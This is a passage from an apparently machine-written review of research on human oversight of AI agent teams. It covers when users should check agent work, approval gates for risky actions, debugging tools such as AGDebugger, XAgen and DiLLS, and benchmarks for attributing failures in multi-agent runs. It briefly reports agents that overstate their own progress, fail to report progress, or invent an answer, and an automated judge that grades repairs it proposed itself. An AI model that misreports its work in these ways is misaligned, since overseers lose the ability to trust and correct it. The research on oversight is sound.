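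Agents paired with simulated users usually produced better results than agents working alone, but left more tasks unfinished. In travel planning with GPT-4o as the agent, finished plans scored 0.667 out of 1 for the pair and 0.591 for the agent alone. But the pairs finished only 73.5% of their plans within the 30-step limit, compared with 87.3% for the agent alone. If an unfinished plan counts as zero, the pair averages 0.735 × 0.667 = 0.49, slightly below the agent alone at 0.873 × 0.591 = 0.52. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the pair still averages more, at 0.64 compared with 0.57.

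The 99 real users took part in 150 sessions and finished every task. Evaluators preferred the joint result to the autonomous agent's for 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of related-work sections. The 95% confidence interval for related work is 53% to 79%, so the advantage there could be quite small.

This is the best evidence here that user control improves results, but the comparison favours the pairs because the autonomous agent received only the initial request. If a user mentions halfway through that she hates early flights, she will prefer the plan that avoids them. Supplying preferences is a real advantage of taking part, though an agent that asked a few good questions at the start might have gained much of it without further supervision. The win rates also don't measure whether users caught factual errors.

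People used their freedom to take over. Between 21% and 32% of their actions changed the workspace directly, and most of the rest were messages. In a smaller test with professional travel planners and data analysts, 70% preferred this arrangement to having to take turns with the agent. But Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of the sessions with real users, such as agents that worked without reporting their progress. Satisfaction was lowest for the related-work task (3.06 out of 5), where users often had to give step-by-step instructions.

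Mozannar and colleagues also report benefits from human participation, but their quantitative test of interaction used simulated users on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants. Their studies with real people were qualitative. Simulated users can show whether extra information would help the agents, but not whether a busy person would provide it or notice that something was wrong. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, real people had all these controls, and most attempts at the aquarium task still ended with a wrong answer.

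### How often to stop the run

A tool can also stop at set points and ask the user whether its work so far is correct. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) developed a model to choose these points. They first watched eight people use three commercial and open-source agents. Participants usually checked whether the final result looked right and, if it didn't, searched the steps from the beginning, told the agent what to correct and waited while it redid the work.

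The model assumes that one mistake makes every later step wrong until somebody corrects it. If all steps are alike and the checkpoints are fixed, the expected time to get past the next checkpoint, L steps away, is:

V(L) = c + Σ pᵐ⁻¹(1 − p) × [m·d + k + (L − m + 1)·r + V(L − m + 1)], summed over m = 1 to L

Here p is the chance that the agent does a step correctly, and m is the position of the first mistake. The user takes c seconds to confirm the work at a checkpoint, d seconds to inspect each step when looking for a mistake, and k seconds to explain the correction. The agent takes r seconds to redo a step. V appears again on the right because the agent may make another mistake after the correction. In the full version, all these values can vary from step to step, and a program finds the checkpoints that minimise the total.

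Zhou and colleagues used a 12-step image-editing task in which each step was 91% reliable and took 10 seconds to redo. In a simulation of a longer version, confirming took 10 seconds and inspecting a step took 3 seconds. The example below combines these figures. It leaves out the 120 seconds for the first run and the time spent explaining corrections, because both are the same however often the user checks.

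The agent makes 12 × 0.09 / 0.91 = 1.19 mistakes on average, and each one leads to an extra confirmation. Checking every step therefore takes 13.19 confirmations, or 132 seconds. The further a mistake is from the next checkpoint, the more steps the agent has to repeat. With a check after every third step, it repeats one to three steps per mistake, while with a single check at the end, a mistake in the first step means repeating all twelve.

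| When the user checks | Confirming | Finding mistakes | Redoing steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 132 s | 4 s | 12 s | 147 s |
| After every third step | 52 s | 7 s | 24 s | 82 s |
| Only at the end | 22 s | 17 s | 77 s | 116 s |

Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. Checking every third step is the quickest of these three schedules. Checking every fourth step would take 80 seconds and every sixth 84, so a builder who avoids the extremes doesn't need to find the best interval.

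However, the model counts a second of waiting the same as a second of attention. If the user can do something else while the agent redoes its work, only the time she spends confirming and searching matters. That is 39 seconds with one check at the end and 59 with a check after every third step, so the more autonomous schedule is better. The difference could disappear if shorter stretches of work are quicker to confirm. In the experiment described below, the average confirmation took 38% less time with intermediate checks, and at that rate both schedules would need about 39 seconds of attention.

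Agents that rarely make mistakes need fewer checkpoints, at least when time is the only concern. If each step were 99% reliable, a single check at the end would take about 21 seconds in total, compared with about 44 seconds for a check after every third step.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model's checkpoints with 48 people and a simulated agent that made mistakes taken from real runs. Participants did a shopping task, an image-editing task and a cooking game, once with intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end. Intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%), and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The intermediate checks saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late.

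The main comparison seems to cover only runs with a mistake. In the example above, 0.91¹² or 32% of runs would contain no mistakes, and in those runs additional checks only take up time. The researchers also didn't ask participants to check every step, so the experiment supports moderate checking over checking at the end but doesn't show how either compares with checking every step.

A more serious limitation is that the model assumes every check reveals whether the work is correct. In the researchers' preliminary study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. If users missed 46% of errors at each check, as they did with the original Magentic-UI display, a mistake in the first step would get past four checks about 4% of the time, but only if the misses were independent. They are unlikely to be, because someone who doesn't think to ask about resident prices at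 the first checkpoint probably won't at the fourth. Frequent checks are therefore most useful for errors the user can recognise when she looks.

### What people prefer and what they should trust

The 39 people who preferred intermediate checks had a good reason, since the checks usually saved them time. Their preference doesn't show that they had learned when to trust the agent. The experiments with real users measured different things, and only some of those measures help show whether users learned this.

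| Study | How people felt about the design | Whether trust matched reliability |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | No significant change in subjective trust | No improvement from taking part |
| Feng and colleagues (Cocoa) | Easier to steer | Not reported |
| Shao and colleagues | Satisfaction from 3.06 to 4.06 out of 5, depending on the task | Not reported |
| Zhou and colleagues | 81% preferred intermediate checks | Not reported |
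| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (final study) | More confident when they accepted wrong answers | Confidence became less useful for identifying wrong answers |

Both studies that tested whether users' trust matched the agent's reliability had disappointing results. Builders shouldn't assume that giving users more to do will teach them when to be suspicious, though neither result rules out better designs. When an agent is often wrong, a good design should make users trust many of its results less, which could lower the design's satisfaction ratings.

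### Asking only about risky actions

Builders can also let agents run freely and have them ask for approval only when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. The model by Zhou and colleagues can't be used to identify these moments in its current form, because it measures only time. An email to the wrong person and a badly applied image filter might both take ten seconds to redo, but nobody can unsend the email. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is, but they did not test this.

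The data from He and colleagues give us reason not to rely on people to be more careful when more is at stake. In a pilot study, participants considered the tasks involving money and a television repair riskier than those involving an alarm, a flight and a trip. In the main study, most people trusted the plans for all three riskier tasks, even though these plans were all imperfect. We can't tell how much the risk itself affected their trust, because the three low-risk tasks all had correct plans. A fair test would need good and bad plans at both levels of risk.

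Software would also have to decide which actions are risky. A fixed rule, such as always asking before a payment, is easy to understand but covers only the cases its author thought of. Another AI model can judge less predictable actions, as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode does, but it will make mistakes.

Suppose agents request 1,000 actions, of which 30 are harmful, and an automated reviewer flags 80% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. The user sees only the flagged requests, about 73, and a third of them are harmful, so she has good reason to read each one. If she refuses 90% of the harmful requests she sees, she stops about 22. Of the eight or so she doesn't stop, six were never shown to her. To stop as many without the reviewer, she would have to read all 1,000 requests and catch 72% of the harmful ones. Whether she could do this depends on how tired she gets,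 so an experiment on automated reviewers would have to last long enough for people to tire.

Requiring approval based on risk also works better for harmful actions than for wrong information. In the release-notes run, the software would ask the developer before publishing the page but not before writing the heading, because no sensible rule would treat that as dangerous. If the approval request also showed the repository's version number next to the heading, she could see the mismatch before approving.

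## Debugging tools for developers and their user studies

Even after someone corrects the wrong heading on the website, the multi-agent tool may make the same kind of mistake in the notes for version 3.3. To prevent that, the developer has to find out which agent went wrong and why, make a change, and check that it works. Three groups of researchers have built software for this, and each began by asking people how they do it now.

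### Why reading a failed run is slow

For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) interviewed five Microsoft developers who had built multi-agent software. The developers printed every message between agents to the screen, saved the output as one text file and read it afterwards. One task could produce 100 messages or more. The two failed runs later used in the study had 71 and 90 messages, and the longer log was about 7,200 words, which takes half an hour to read at an ordinary pace. Some messages, such as the output of scripts that agents have written, are also hard to interpret.

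Logs are also hard to follow because they list messages by time, so messages about the same part of the plan can be far apart. For *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who had worked on multi-agent projects, five of them PhD students. The interviewees usually started by reconstructing what the agents had been trying to do, then looked for behaviour that could explain the failure, and finally worked out how that behaviour fitted into the rest of the run. Some took notes to connect related messages. One pointed out that a failed action may not matter if a later one makes up for it. In the release-notes run, a repository query that fails once and then succeeds would stand out in the log, while "Version 3.1" would look like ordinary text.

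In *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people at one multinational organisation, including two domain experts with little knowledge of AI. One developer had to add logging by hand because the existing logs were incomplete. Another passed each agent's output through ordinary code before the next agent received it, and often couldn't tell whether the agent or the code was at fault. A third sometimes waited ten minutes for a whole workflow to finish to check one fix. Interviewees wanted a clear view of which agent had done what, automatic checks on the output, and breakpoints, which pause a program at a chosen step.

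Two of the five Microsoft developers also asked for breakpoints, and four complained that they had to restart from the beginning to test any change. Both samples are small, but the two groups worked at different companies, so the complaints are not limited to one company.

### AGDebugger: editing a message and continuing

Epperson and colleagues built AGDebugger to debug teams of agents that communicate by messages. The developer can let the messages run or step through them one at a time. Before an agent processes a message, AGDebugger saves the state of every agent. If the developer later edits an old message, AGDebugger restores the agents to that moment and starts a new branch of the run with the edited message. It keeps the old branch and shows the branches side by side in a diagram. The developer can also go back without changing anything, to see whether the agents do the same thing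 again.

AGDebugger restores an agent's state only approximately. For a web-browsing agent, it saves the page's address and scroll position but not everything happening on the website. It also can't undo actions such as sending an email. If the developer reruns the release-notes job from an early message, the publisher will post another page to the company's website unless she disconnects it first.

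In the first of the user study's two parts, six people examined two failed runs by Magentic-One, a team of five AI agents from Microsoft. One task was to find how many at bats a baseball player had in 1977, and the agents often gave the figure for a more famous teammate. Participants knew the correct answer and had 15 minutes per run to describe what had gone wrong. They used AGDebugger for one run and, for the other, a version without the branch diagram or the ability to go back.

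Epperson and colleagues judged the descriptions equally good with both versions. The study therefore found no improvement in locating errors, although six participants are too few to rule one out. Five of the six preferred the full version, mainly because they could edit messages, but they spent about ten of the 15 minutes reading before they tried an edit.

In the second part, eight other people received a list of the errors the first group had found. They had 30 minutes to get the agents to produce the correct answer for one of the runs, and two succeeded. Fourteen of their 24 edits made an instruction more specific, for example by telling the web agent to sort a table before reading the first row. Everyone used the full version, so we can't tell how many would have succeeded without it.

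Participants still rated being able to go back and edit at 4.9 out of 5. Many said that editing helped them understand how the agents worked, which is plausible, but the researchers didn't test this. Some edits failed because participants didn't know the agents well enough. For instance, they told the web agent to visit several sites when it could handle only one task per instruction. Both successful participants had edited messages near the start of the run. Epperson and colleagues suggest that later edits have less effect because the model also receives a long history of unedited messages, but two participants are weak evidence for this.

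### What editing and rerunning can establish

An edit tests what would have happened if an agent had sent a different message. Suppose the developer goes back to the summariser's draft, changes "Version 3.1" to "Version 3.2" and lets the reviewer and publisher continue. If the published page is now correct, the summariser's message contributed to the error, but she still doesn't know why the summariser wrote 3.1. To test her suspicion about the old bug, she can go back one message further, delete "first seen in 3.1" from the collector's list and run the summariser again.

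Editing a message can fix the output even when that message wasn't at fault. Adding "this release is 3.2" to the collector's list would probably fix the heading too, but the collector had done exactly what it was asked to do. A message can also be at fault even if correcting it doesn't fix the output. If the publisher also had an old template with "3.1" in the title, the page would still be wrong after a perfect correction to the draft.

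How much a developer can learn from one rerun depends on what would have happened without her edit. The reviewer and publisher will almost always leave the heading as it is, so if the page is correct after she changes the draft, she can be fairly sure her change was the reason. But the summariser's answer can vary from run to run. If it misreads the remark in 40% of runs, the heading will be right 60% of the time even after an edit that has no effect, so a developer who reruns it only once could easily conclude that the edit worked.

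The table shows how often a useless edit would appear to work, assuming that the reruns are independent.

| How often the summariser makes the mistake | Correct in 1 rerun | Correct in all 5 reruns | Correct in all 20 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of runs | 60% | 8% | Less than 0.01% |
| 5% of runs | 95% | 77% | 36% |

Five correct reruns are reasonable evidence against a frequent mistake but almost no evidence against a rare one. If the summariser makes the mistake in 5% of runs, the developer would need 59 correct reruns in a row to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

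The developer usually won't know how often the mistake occurs, so she should also rerun the unedited version. Suppose the heading is right in 12 of 20 unedited runs and in all 20 edited ones. If the edit had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 0.3% of the time. With the same percentages but only 10 runs of each version (6 of 10 and 10 of 10), the figure is about 9%.

Repeated runs from one saved state show only that an edit works for this release. Deleting the remark about the old bug won't help with version 3.3, whose list may contain a different misleading number. A general instruction to take the version number from the user's request might help, and the developer could test it on several past releases.

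In the AGDebugger study, the agents had consistently failed at both tasks, so the two successes are less likely to be luck. But Epperson and colleagues don't report repeating the successful edits, and they acknowledge that it is hard to tell a reliable fix from a lucky run.

### XAgen: a flowchart and an automatic judge

Wang and colleagues designed XAgen for people with different levels of technical knowledge. It works with teams of agents built in CrewAI, a programming framework. It reads the team's configuration and draws the agents, tasks and tools as a flowchart, whose parts become active one by one during the run.

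After each task, a language model judges whether the output meets the requirements. It answers "yes", "no" or "unsure" and gives a short reason. The software counts these answers as 1, 0 and 0.5, and displays the average over past runs as a ring on the flowchart. Users can comment on an output, and the model receives the comment the next time it judges. They can also edit the agents' instructions and run the workflow again.

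An average score of 0.5 could mean that an agent fails half the time or that the judge was unsure every time.

The judge's prompt also has no place for the material that the agent worked from. It includes the task description, the expected output, any comments from users and the agent's answer. In the release-notes run, the judge would have no reliable way to detect that the heading was wrong unless the task description or a comment mentioned version 3.2.

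Eight people from the researchers' organisation debugged two teams of AI agents, one using XAgen and the other using raw logs with AgentOps, a commercial monitoring product. One team designed a webpage, and the other wrote the related-work section of an academic paper. The researchers had set up both teams to produce poor results, such as an unstyled page. Participants had 20 minutes per session to find the problems and improve the agents' instructions.

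Participants rated XAgen higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction, and they liked the flowchart best. Some copied the judge's reasons into the agents' instructions, and one found its feedback "sometimes even more thorough than my own". Copying the reasons saves time, but the same judge then evaluates the repair it suggested. If its interpretation of the task is wrong, the new version may score higher without being any better.

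The user study in *XAgen* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured only participants' opinions. The version published in April reports that the tool helped users locate failures more easily, but this seems to rest on how easy participants found it. The 2025 version lists the time needed to find errors and the accuracy of corrections as measures for future work.

### DiLLS: from the plan to a single operation

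Sheng and colleagues' tool, DiLLS, rearranges the log by purpose. At the top level, a table lists each plan the agents tried, the actions in it, the agents involved and whether each action was completed, failed or never started. A warning icon between two plans opens an explanation of why the first one failed. The developer can open an action to see its operations, such as reading a webpage, with a summary of each result. At the lowest level, the developer can read the original log entry.

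In the release-notes run, the top level would probably show four completed actions, and nothing would direct the developer to the summariser. DiLLS should be more useful when agents get stuck, skip a step or keep changing their plan, because the table shows these problems.

Some of the information comes from asking the agents to assess their own progress, so it can be wrong. One participant compared a plan with the previous one and then checked the details. She found that the agents had counted finding an article's address as progress, although they couldn't extract the information they needed and the same thing had happened under the previous plan.

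In the user study, 12 people experienced in building multi-agent systems each examined two failed Magentic-One runs for 20 minutes, using DiLLS for one and a chronological log for the other. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log. The gain was clearest for poor plans and skipped actions.

This measures performance, but we don't know how many of the reports were correct. Sheng and colleagues asked participants for evidence of each failure but had no list of actual failures to check the reports against. The additional reports could be genuine faults or harmless detours that the summary made easier to see. The count also doesn't show whether participants found the decisive error, and reporting only that error may be more helpful than reporting four others. Average confidence also rose, from 3.42 to 4.50 out of 5, but the new Magentic-UI display had made people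 more confident when they were wrong.

The researchers used agreement between participants as a partial substitute for a list of correct answers. Three people examined each run with each display. All three identified 58% of the failures when using DiLLS and 20% when using the log. But these percentages appear to count types of failure, of which there were only four, rather than individual faults. The DiLLS figures match 12 items identified 29 times in total, whereas the 12 participants reported about 44 failures. Three people could therefore agree that the planning was poor while thinking of different plans. They had also read the same summary, so they may have agreed on a mistake in it.

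Wu and colleagues used known answers to test Trace2Flow, though with a single agent. With Trace2Flow's graph, people recognised more failed tasks, recalled 94% of the agent's main steps, compared with 78% without it, and correctly answered 82% of the questions about the process, compared with 57%. A similar test for multi-agent tools could ask participants to name the agent and step at fault. Researchers could establish the correct answer beforehand by editing that step and rerunning it many times.

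### What tracing products offer

Developers can already edit and rerun steps in a commercial product. LangChain makes LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents as a graph of connected steps, and LangSmith, a product for recording and examining their runs. LangChain's *How to use Studio* explains how to pause before or after a chosen step, edit its output and continue in a new branch. Developers can also rerun from that step without an edit, so they can compare the edited and unedited runs.

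LangChain warns that every step after the chosen point runs again, including requests to outside services, and may give different results. If the builder has packaged several agents as a subgraph, the software treats them as one step by default. With the summariser and reviewer packaged together, the developer could go back to the collector's list but not to the draft, unless she configured the subgraph to save its own states.

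Langfuse, another tracing product, draws runs as diagrams. *Graph View* (Kabardin, 2026) announced two layouts in July, and Langfuse's *Agent Graphs* explains them. The aggregated layout merges repeated steps into one box with a counter, so a developer could quickly see that the summariser and reviewer had exchanged drafts eight times. The expanded layout gives every call its own box, which makes it easier to find the draft where "3.1" first appeared. For runs that don't come from LangGraph, Langfuse infers the connections from the timing and nesting of the steps, so an arrow from the collector to the summariser doesn't prove that the summariser used the collector's list.

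LangChain also sells tools that diagnose failures automatically. LangChain's *Polly is generally available everywhere you work in LangSmith* (2026) describes Polly, an assistant that the company says can find the failure in a 300-step trace. Tannyhill's *Introducing LangSmith Engine* (2026) announced a second product, which looks for failures across many runs. According to LangChain's *Find and fix your agent's failures with LangSmith Engine*, it scans new traces every six hours by default, groups recurring problems, and proposes a cause and a fix for each. It also links to the traces behind the diagnosis so that a person can review them before accepting the fix.

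Engine looks for recurring problems, so it could be useful if the summariser often confuses version numbers, but it may not report a heading that was wrong only once. It also sends the company's traces to language models that LangChain manages, which matters if the traces contain confidential documents. None of this shows how often Engine's diagnoses are right. Researchers have separate benchmarks for testing whether software can identify the agent and step responsible for an error.

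The two products cover most of what XAgen does, including the diagram, the automatic evaluation and the use of human feedback. LangSmith Studio has a slider for the level of detail, and Langfuse can merge repeated steps, but neither company's guide describes a summary like the one in DiLLS, which is organised by plan and gives the reason for each change of plan. The guides also don't describe a side-by-side diagram of edited branches like the one in AGDebugger.

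None of the research tools or product guides describes a button that would run the edited and unedited versions of a step 20 times each and count the successes. LangSmith can run an agent on a set of test cases, which would help the developer check a new instruction against past releases. To repeat one edit from the middle of a failed run, she would probably have to write a short script.

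## How well software can identify the agent and step that caused a failure

Products such as LangSmith Engine propose a cause for a failed run, but a developer who trusts a wrong diagnosis may change the wrong agent. Researchers test automatic diagnosis on logs of failed runs for which experts have already marked the responsible agent and step. In 2025, simple methods identified the right step in about one in seven runs. By October 2026, a more elaborate method identified it in a little under half, though it did worse on long logs. Some of the remaining errors are hard to interpret because experts don't always agree on the right answer.

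### What counts as the decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the decisive error a formal definition. They treat a run, τ, as a sequence of steps in which one agent acts at a time. Z(τ) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake is a pair (i, t), meaning that agent i did something wrong at step t. Replacing that action with a correct one, and leaving everything before it unchanged, gives a modified run τ′. Then:

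Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0; otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0

A mistake is decisive (Δ = 1) if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the correct answer is the earliest one, which has the smallest t.

In the release-notes run, the orchestrator assigns the work (step 1), the collector returns its list (2), the summariser writes the heading "Version 3.1" (3), the reviewer passes the page (4) and the publisher posts it (5). If the summariser had written "Version 3.2", the page would have been right, so Δ(summariser, 3) = 1. The page would also have been right if the reviewer had sent the draft back to correct the number, so Δ(reviewer, 4) = 1 too, provided we count the omission as a mistake. The summariser's heading is the decisive error because step 3 comes before step 4.

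The summariser isn't solely responsible just because its mistake came first. The reviewer was there to catch bad drafts, and its instructions didn't mention version numbers. If the builder wrote those instructions before the run, the omission can't be the decisive error under the definition, because the builder isn't an agent and took no step. If the orchestrator wrote them at step 1, and we count the omission as a mistake, the decisive error becomes the orchestrator's. The developer would want to improve the instructions in either case. Who is legally responsible to the customer is a separate question.

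*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule for TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed runs by two multi-agent systems and one single agent. If a later agent is explicitly responsible for catching a mistake, the paper attributes the failure to the step where that agent misses it. If the builder had told the reviewer to check version numbers, the answer under this rule would be the reviewer at step 4. But this reviewer had to check only that the page was clear and complete, so the answer is probably still the summariser.

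The original definition is also unclear when either of two mistakes would spoil the result on its own. If the publisher's template also contains an old "3.1", correcting only the template or only the summariser's heading leaves the page wrong, so neither mistake seems decisive. Zhang and colleagues also adjust the steps after the correction "to ensure correctness", which would fix the template and make the summariser's mistake decisive again. But taken literally, this adjustment could make a harmless slip at step 1 decisive, because almost any run succeeds if every later step is correct.

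### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. In 126 of the runs, a program called CaptainAgent had assembled a team specifically for the task. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, the five-agent team that also appeared in the debugging studies. The tasks came from GAIA and AssistantBench, two tests for AI assistants that often require searching the web. CaptainAgent's teams took at most ten steps, while the longest Magentic-One runs took 130.

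Three experts on AI agents labelled the runs. They first divided the logs among themselves and recorded for each one the responsible agent, the decisive step, the reason and whether they had doubts. Each expert had doubts about 15% to 30% of their labels. In a second round they discussed the doubtful cases until they all agreed, and in a third they checked one another's work.

The labelling took 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes of expert time per run. The experts spent some of that time visiting websites, because a log can record that an agent found nothing without showing whether there was anything to find.

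### Three ways of reading a log

The researchers then asked language models to find the same agents and steps by three methods. On a log with 64 steps, these need very different numbers of model calls:

- Whole log at once: the model reads everything and names an agent and a step, which takes one call.
- Step by step: the model reads one more step at a time and stops as soon as it thinks it sees the mistake. This takes up to 64 calls, or 23 if it stops at step 23.
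- Repeated halving: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. Since 64 = 2⁶, it takes six calls.

The amount of computation depends on how much text is read as well as the number of calls. For a 64-step log, repeated halving reads 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 126 steps, about twice as many as reading the log once. On the Magentic-One logs, repeated halving also used about twice as many tokens (units of text) as the single call, and the step-by-step method used five times as many as the single call.

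Each method can also fail differently. If a model wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps and the mistake is at step 40, the step-by-step method reaches the mistake only 14% of the time (0.95³⁹). If each decision in repeated halving is right 90% of the time, all six decisions are right 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Reading everything at once avoids both problems, but the model has to find one step in a long text.

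The table shows the 2025 results with GPT-4o, when the model didn't know the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Right agent, CaptainAgent teams | Right step, CaptainAgent teams | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| Whole log at once | 51% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
| Step by step | 26% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| Repeated halving | 30% | 17% | 36% | 7% |

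On the short CaptainAgent logs, all three methods found the exact step less often than guessing would. On the Magentic-One logs, the best method found it in five runs (9%) and the worst in two.

Zhang and colleagues found that reading the whole log was the best method for identifying the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, while going step by step was best for identifying the step, with 14.2%. The figures are averages over both kinds of log, with and without the correct answer.

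Identifying the agent that caused a failure is easier than identifying the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in a run, so a program can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. Some agents also fail much more often than others. In TraceElephant, agents that do practical work, such as browsing the web or editing code, caused around half of the failures. A program that always named the agent doing such work could therefore score fairly well without reading the log.

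Zhang and colleagues report that the methods were more reliable across many runs than on any one run, because all three correctly showed that Magentic-One's web-browsing agent made the most decisive errors. This finding has the same problem, since a program that always blamed that agent would have produced the same result.

An approximate location may be good enough for a developer. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the right one, the method that reads the whole log succeeded on 43% of the Magentic-One runs. Those logs average about 52 steps, so a developer would have to read only 11 steps instead of 52, but more than half the time the mistake would be outside those 11.

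### Tracing how an error spreads

The simple methods often pick the first step that looks wrong or the step where the failure becomes visible. Newer methods are designed to trace how a mistake spread through the run. They start with a dependency graph, a diagram with an arrow from one step to another when the second used something from the first. In the release-notes run, arrows would lead from the collector's list to the summariser's draft, then to the review, and then to the published page.

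*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method in which a language model draws this graph. The model adds an arrow between two steps only if the later step depended on the earlier one and the earlier one was enough to cause it. The model then makes a first guess at which step was the decisive error. A second stage tests that step and its neighbours with counterfactual checks, which estimate what would have happened if a step had been done correctly.

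For these checks, a model writes a corrected version of the whole log. It then predicts the outcome if the first t steps had been correct and the rest had stayed as they were. S(t) is the similarity between the predicted outcome and the correct answer, and the credit for step t is:

ΔS(t) = S(t) − S(t − 1)

Suppose correcting steps 1 and 2 leaves "3.1" on the predicted page, which then has a similarity of 0.98 to the correct page. Correcting step 3 raises the similarity to 1, so the summariser gets a credit of 0.02. The reviewer gets no credit because the page is already correct by step 4. The method identifies the summariser as the source of the error in this invented case, but only narrowly, because two pages that differ by one digit have a similarity score close to 1.

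When no single correction would prevent a failure, DCFA chooses the step whose correction would help most. In one Magentic-One run, the task was to find the missing character in a short program in the obscure programming language Unlambda. The web agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and another agent invented an answer based on them at step 12. DCFA chose step 12 because correcting either of the earlier steps would only have reduced the problem.

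A month later, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduced EMFA, which starts at the end of the run. It works out from the user's request what a successful result would look like, finds the step where the failure became visible and follows the arrows backwards, collecting steps as it goes. A model then goes forwards through those steps and marks where an error appeared, was passed on, changed or was corrected. In the release-notes run, it should mark the collector's list as correct, the summariser as the source, the reviewer as a carrier and the published page as the symptom.

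EMFA searches separately for loops in which agents repeat the same thing without progress. This gives it at most four candidate steps, and it uses a model to judge which correction would have prevented the failure.

Neither method reruns the agents, as a developer using AGDebugger would. Their counterfactual checks are a model's opinion about what would have happened.

| Method | Base model | Knew the correct answer | Right step, CaptainAgent teams | Right step, Magentic-One |
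|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step (2025) | GPT-4o | No | 15% | 9% |
| DCFA | GPT-5 | Yes | 48% | 24% |
| DCFA | DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | Yes | 53% | 22% |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | No | 50% | 33% |
| EMFA | Qwen3.5 | No | 40% | 29% |

EMFA's best results correspond to 63 of the 126 CaptainAgent runs and 19 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, or 45% of the whole benchmark. It did better than DCFA on the Magentic-One logs, even though DCFA was given the correct answer. But the two papers used different base models, so the table can't show which method is better.

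The fairest comparison for EMFA is with other methods that weren't given the answer. Of these, CHIEF was the best at finding the step that caused the failure, scoring 46% on the CaptainAgent runs and 29% on the Magentic-One runs. EMFA's lead on Magentic-One is two runs out of 58, and the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so either method could be better there.

A newer language model alone isn't enough to locate failures reliably. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the whole log at once, it found the step that caused the failure in 16% of the CaptainAgent runs and 3% of the Magentic-One runs, about the same as GPT-4o in 2025. EMFA did worse with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 than with the older GPT-4o. One possible reason is that the researchers had developed their prompts with GPT-4o. Stronger models than these are available as of October 2026, so the scores may understate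 what is now possible.

EMFA also relies on rules about responsibility, such as when to blame the author of a plan rather than the agent that carried it out. Liao and colleagues tested it only on Who&When, so we can't tell how much the rules help with diagnosis in general and how much they match the habits of the three experts who labeled that dataset.

Even a method that is usually wrong could save a developer time. Suppose reading a long log takes her 30 minutes and checking a suggested step takes five. If the suggestion is right a third of the time, she needs 5 + ⅔ × 30 = 25 minutes on average. This assumes she recognises the wrong suggestions, which may be difficult because each comes with a plausible explanation. Wang and colleagues warn against using DCFA to decide automatically who is accountable, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for developers, recommends keeping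 people involved in failure attribution.

### Asking for the kind of failure, or for every error

A developer who wants to improve a tool may care less about the exact step than about what keeps going wrong. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, which Cemri and colleagues introduced in 2025, sorts failures into 14 types. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. The types fall into three groups, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes as follows:

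- System design issues include agents that violate their task or role, and runs with no condition for stopping.
- Inter-agent misalignment includes agents that restart a conversation, drift away from the task or ignore what another agent told them.
- Task verification covers missing or incorrect checks.

The reviewer's approval of "Version 3.1" would fit MAST's "incorrect verification" type. That label would draw attention to the reviewer, although the summariser made the decisive error.

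A language model can apply these labels quite well. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) cites a validation in which a model's labels matched those of experts 94% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both figures refer to the same labels, chance agreement was about 74%, since (0.94 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.77. Chance agreement was probably this high because most of the 14 types are absent from most runs, so two people who usually answered "no" would often agree. The 94% is still good, but comparing it with the scores for finding a step makes it look much more impressive than it is.

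Finding a type of failure in a failed run doesn't show that it caused the run to fail. Incorrect verification, for example, does no harm when the work being checked is already correct. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to both failed and successful agent runs. With GPT-OSS-120B, incorrect verification appeared in 94% of the failed runs and 50% of the successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 66% and 14%.

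*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether software can find every error in a run and identify its location and category. It contains 148 traces with 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per trace. The traces for general questions come from a manager agent working with a search agent, and those for programming tasks come from a single agent. Some errors are trivial, such as printing a list of files in the wrong format, while others change the outcome.

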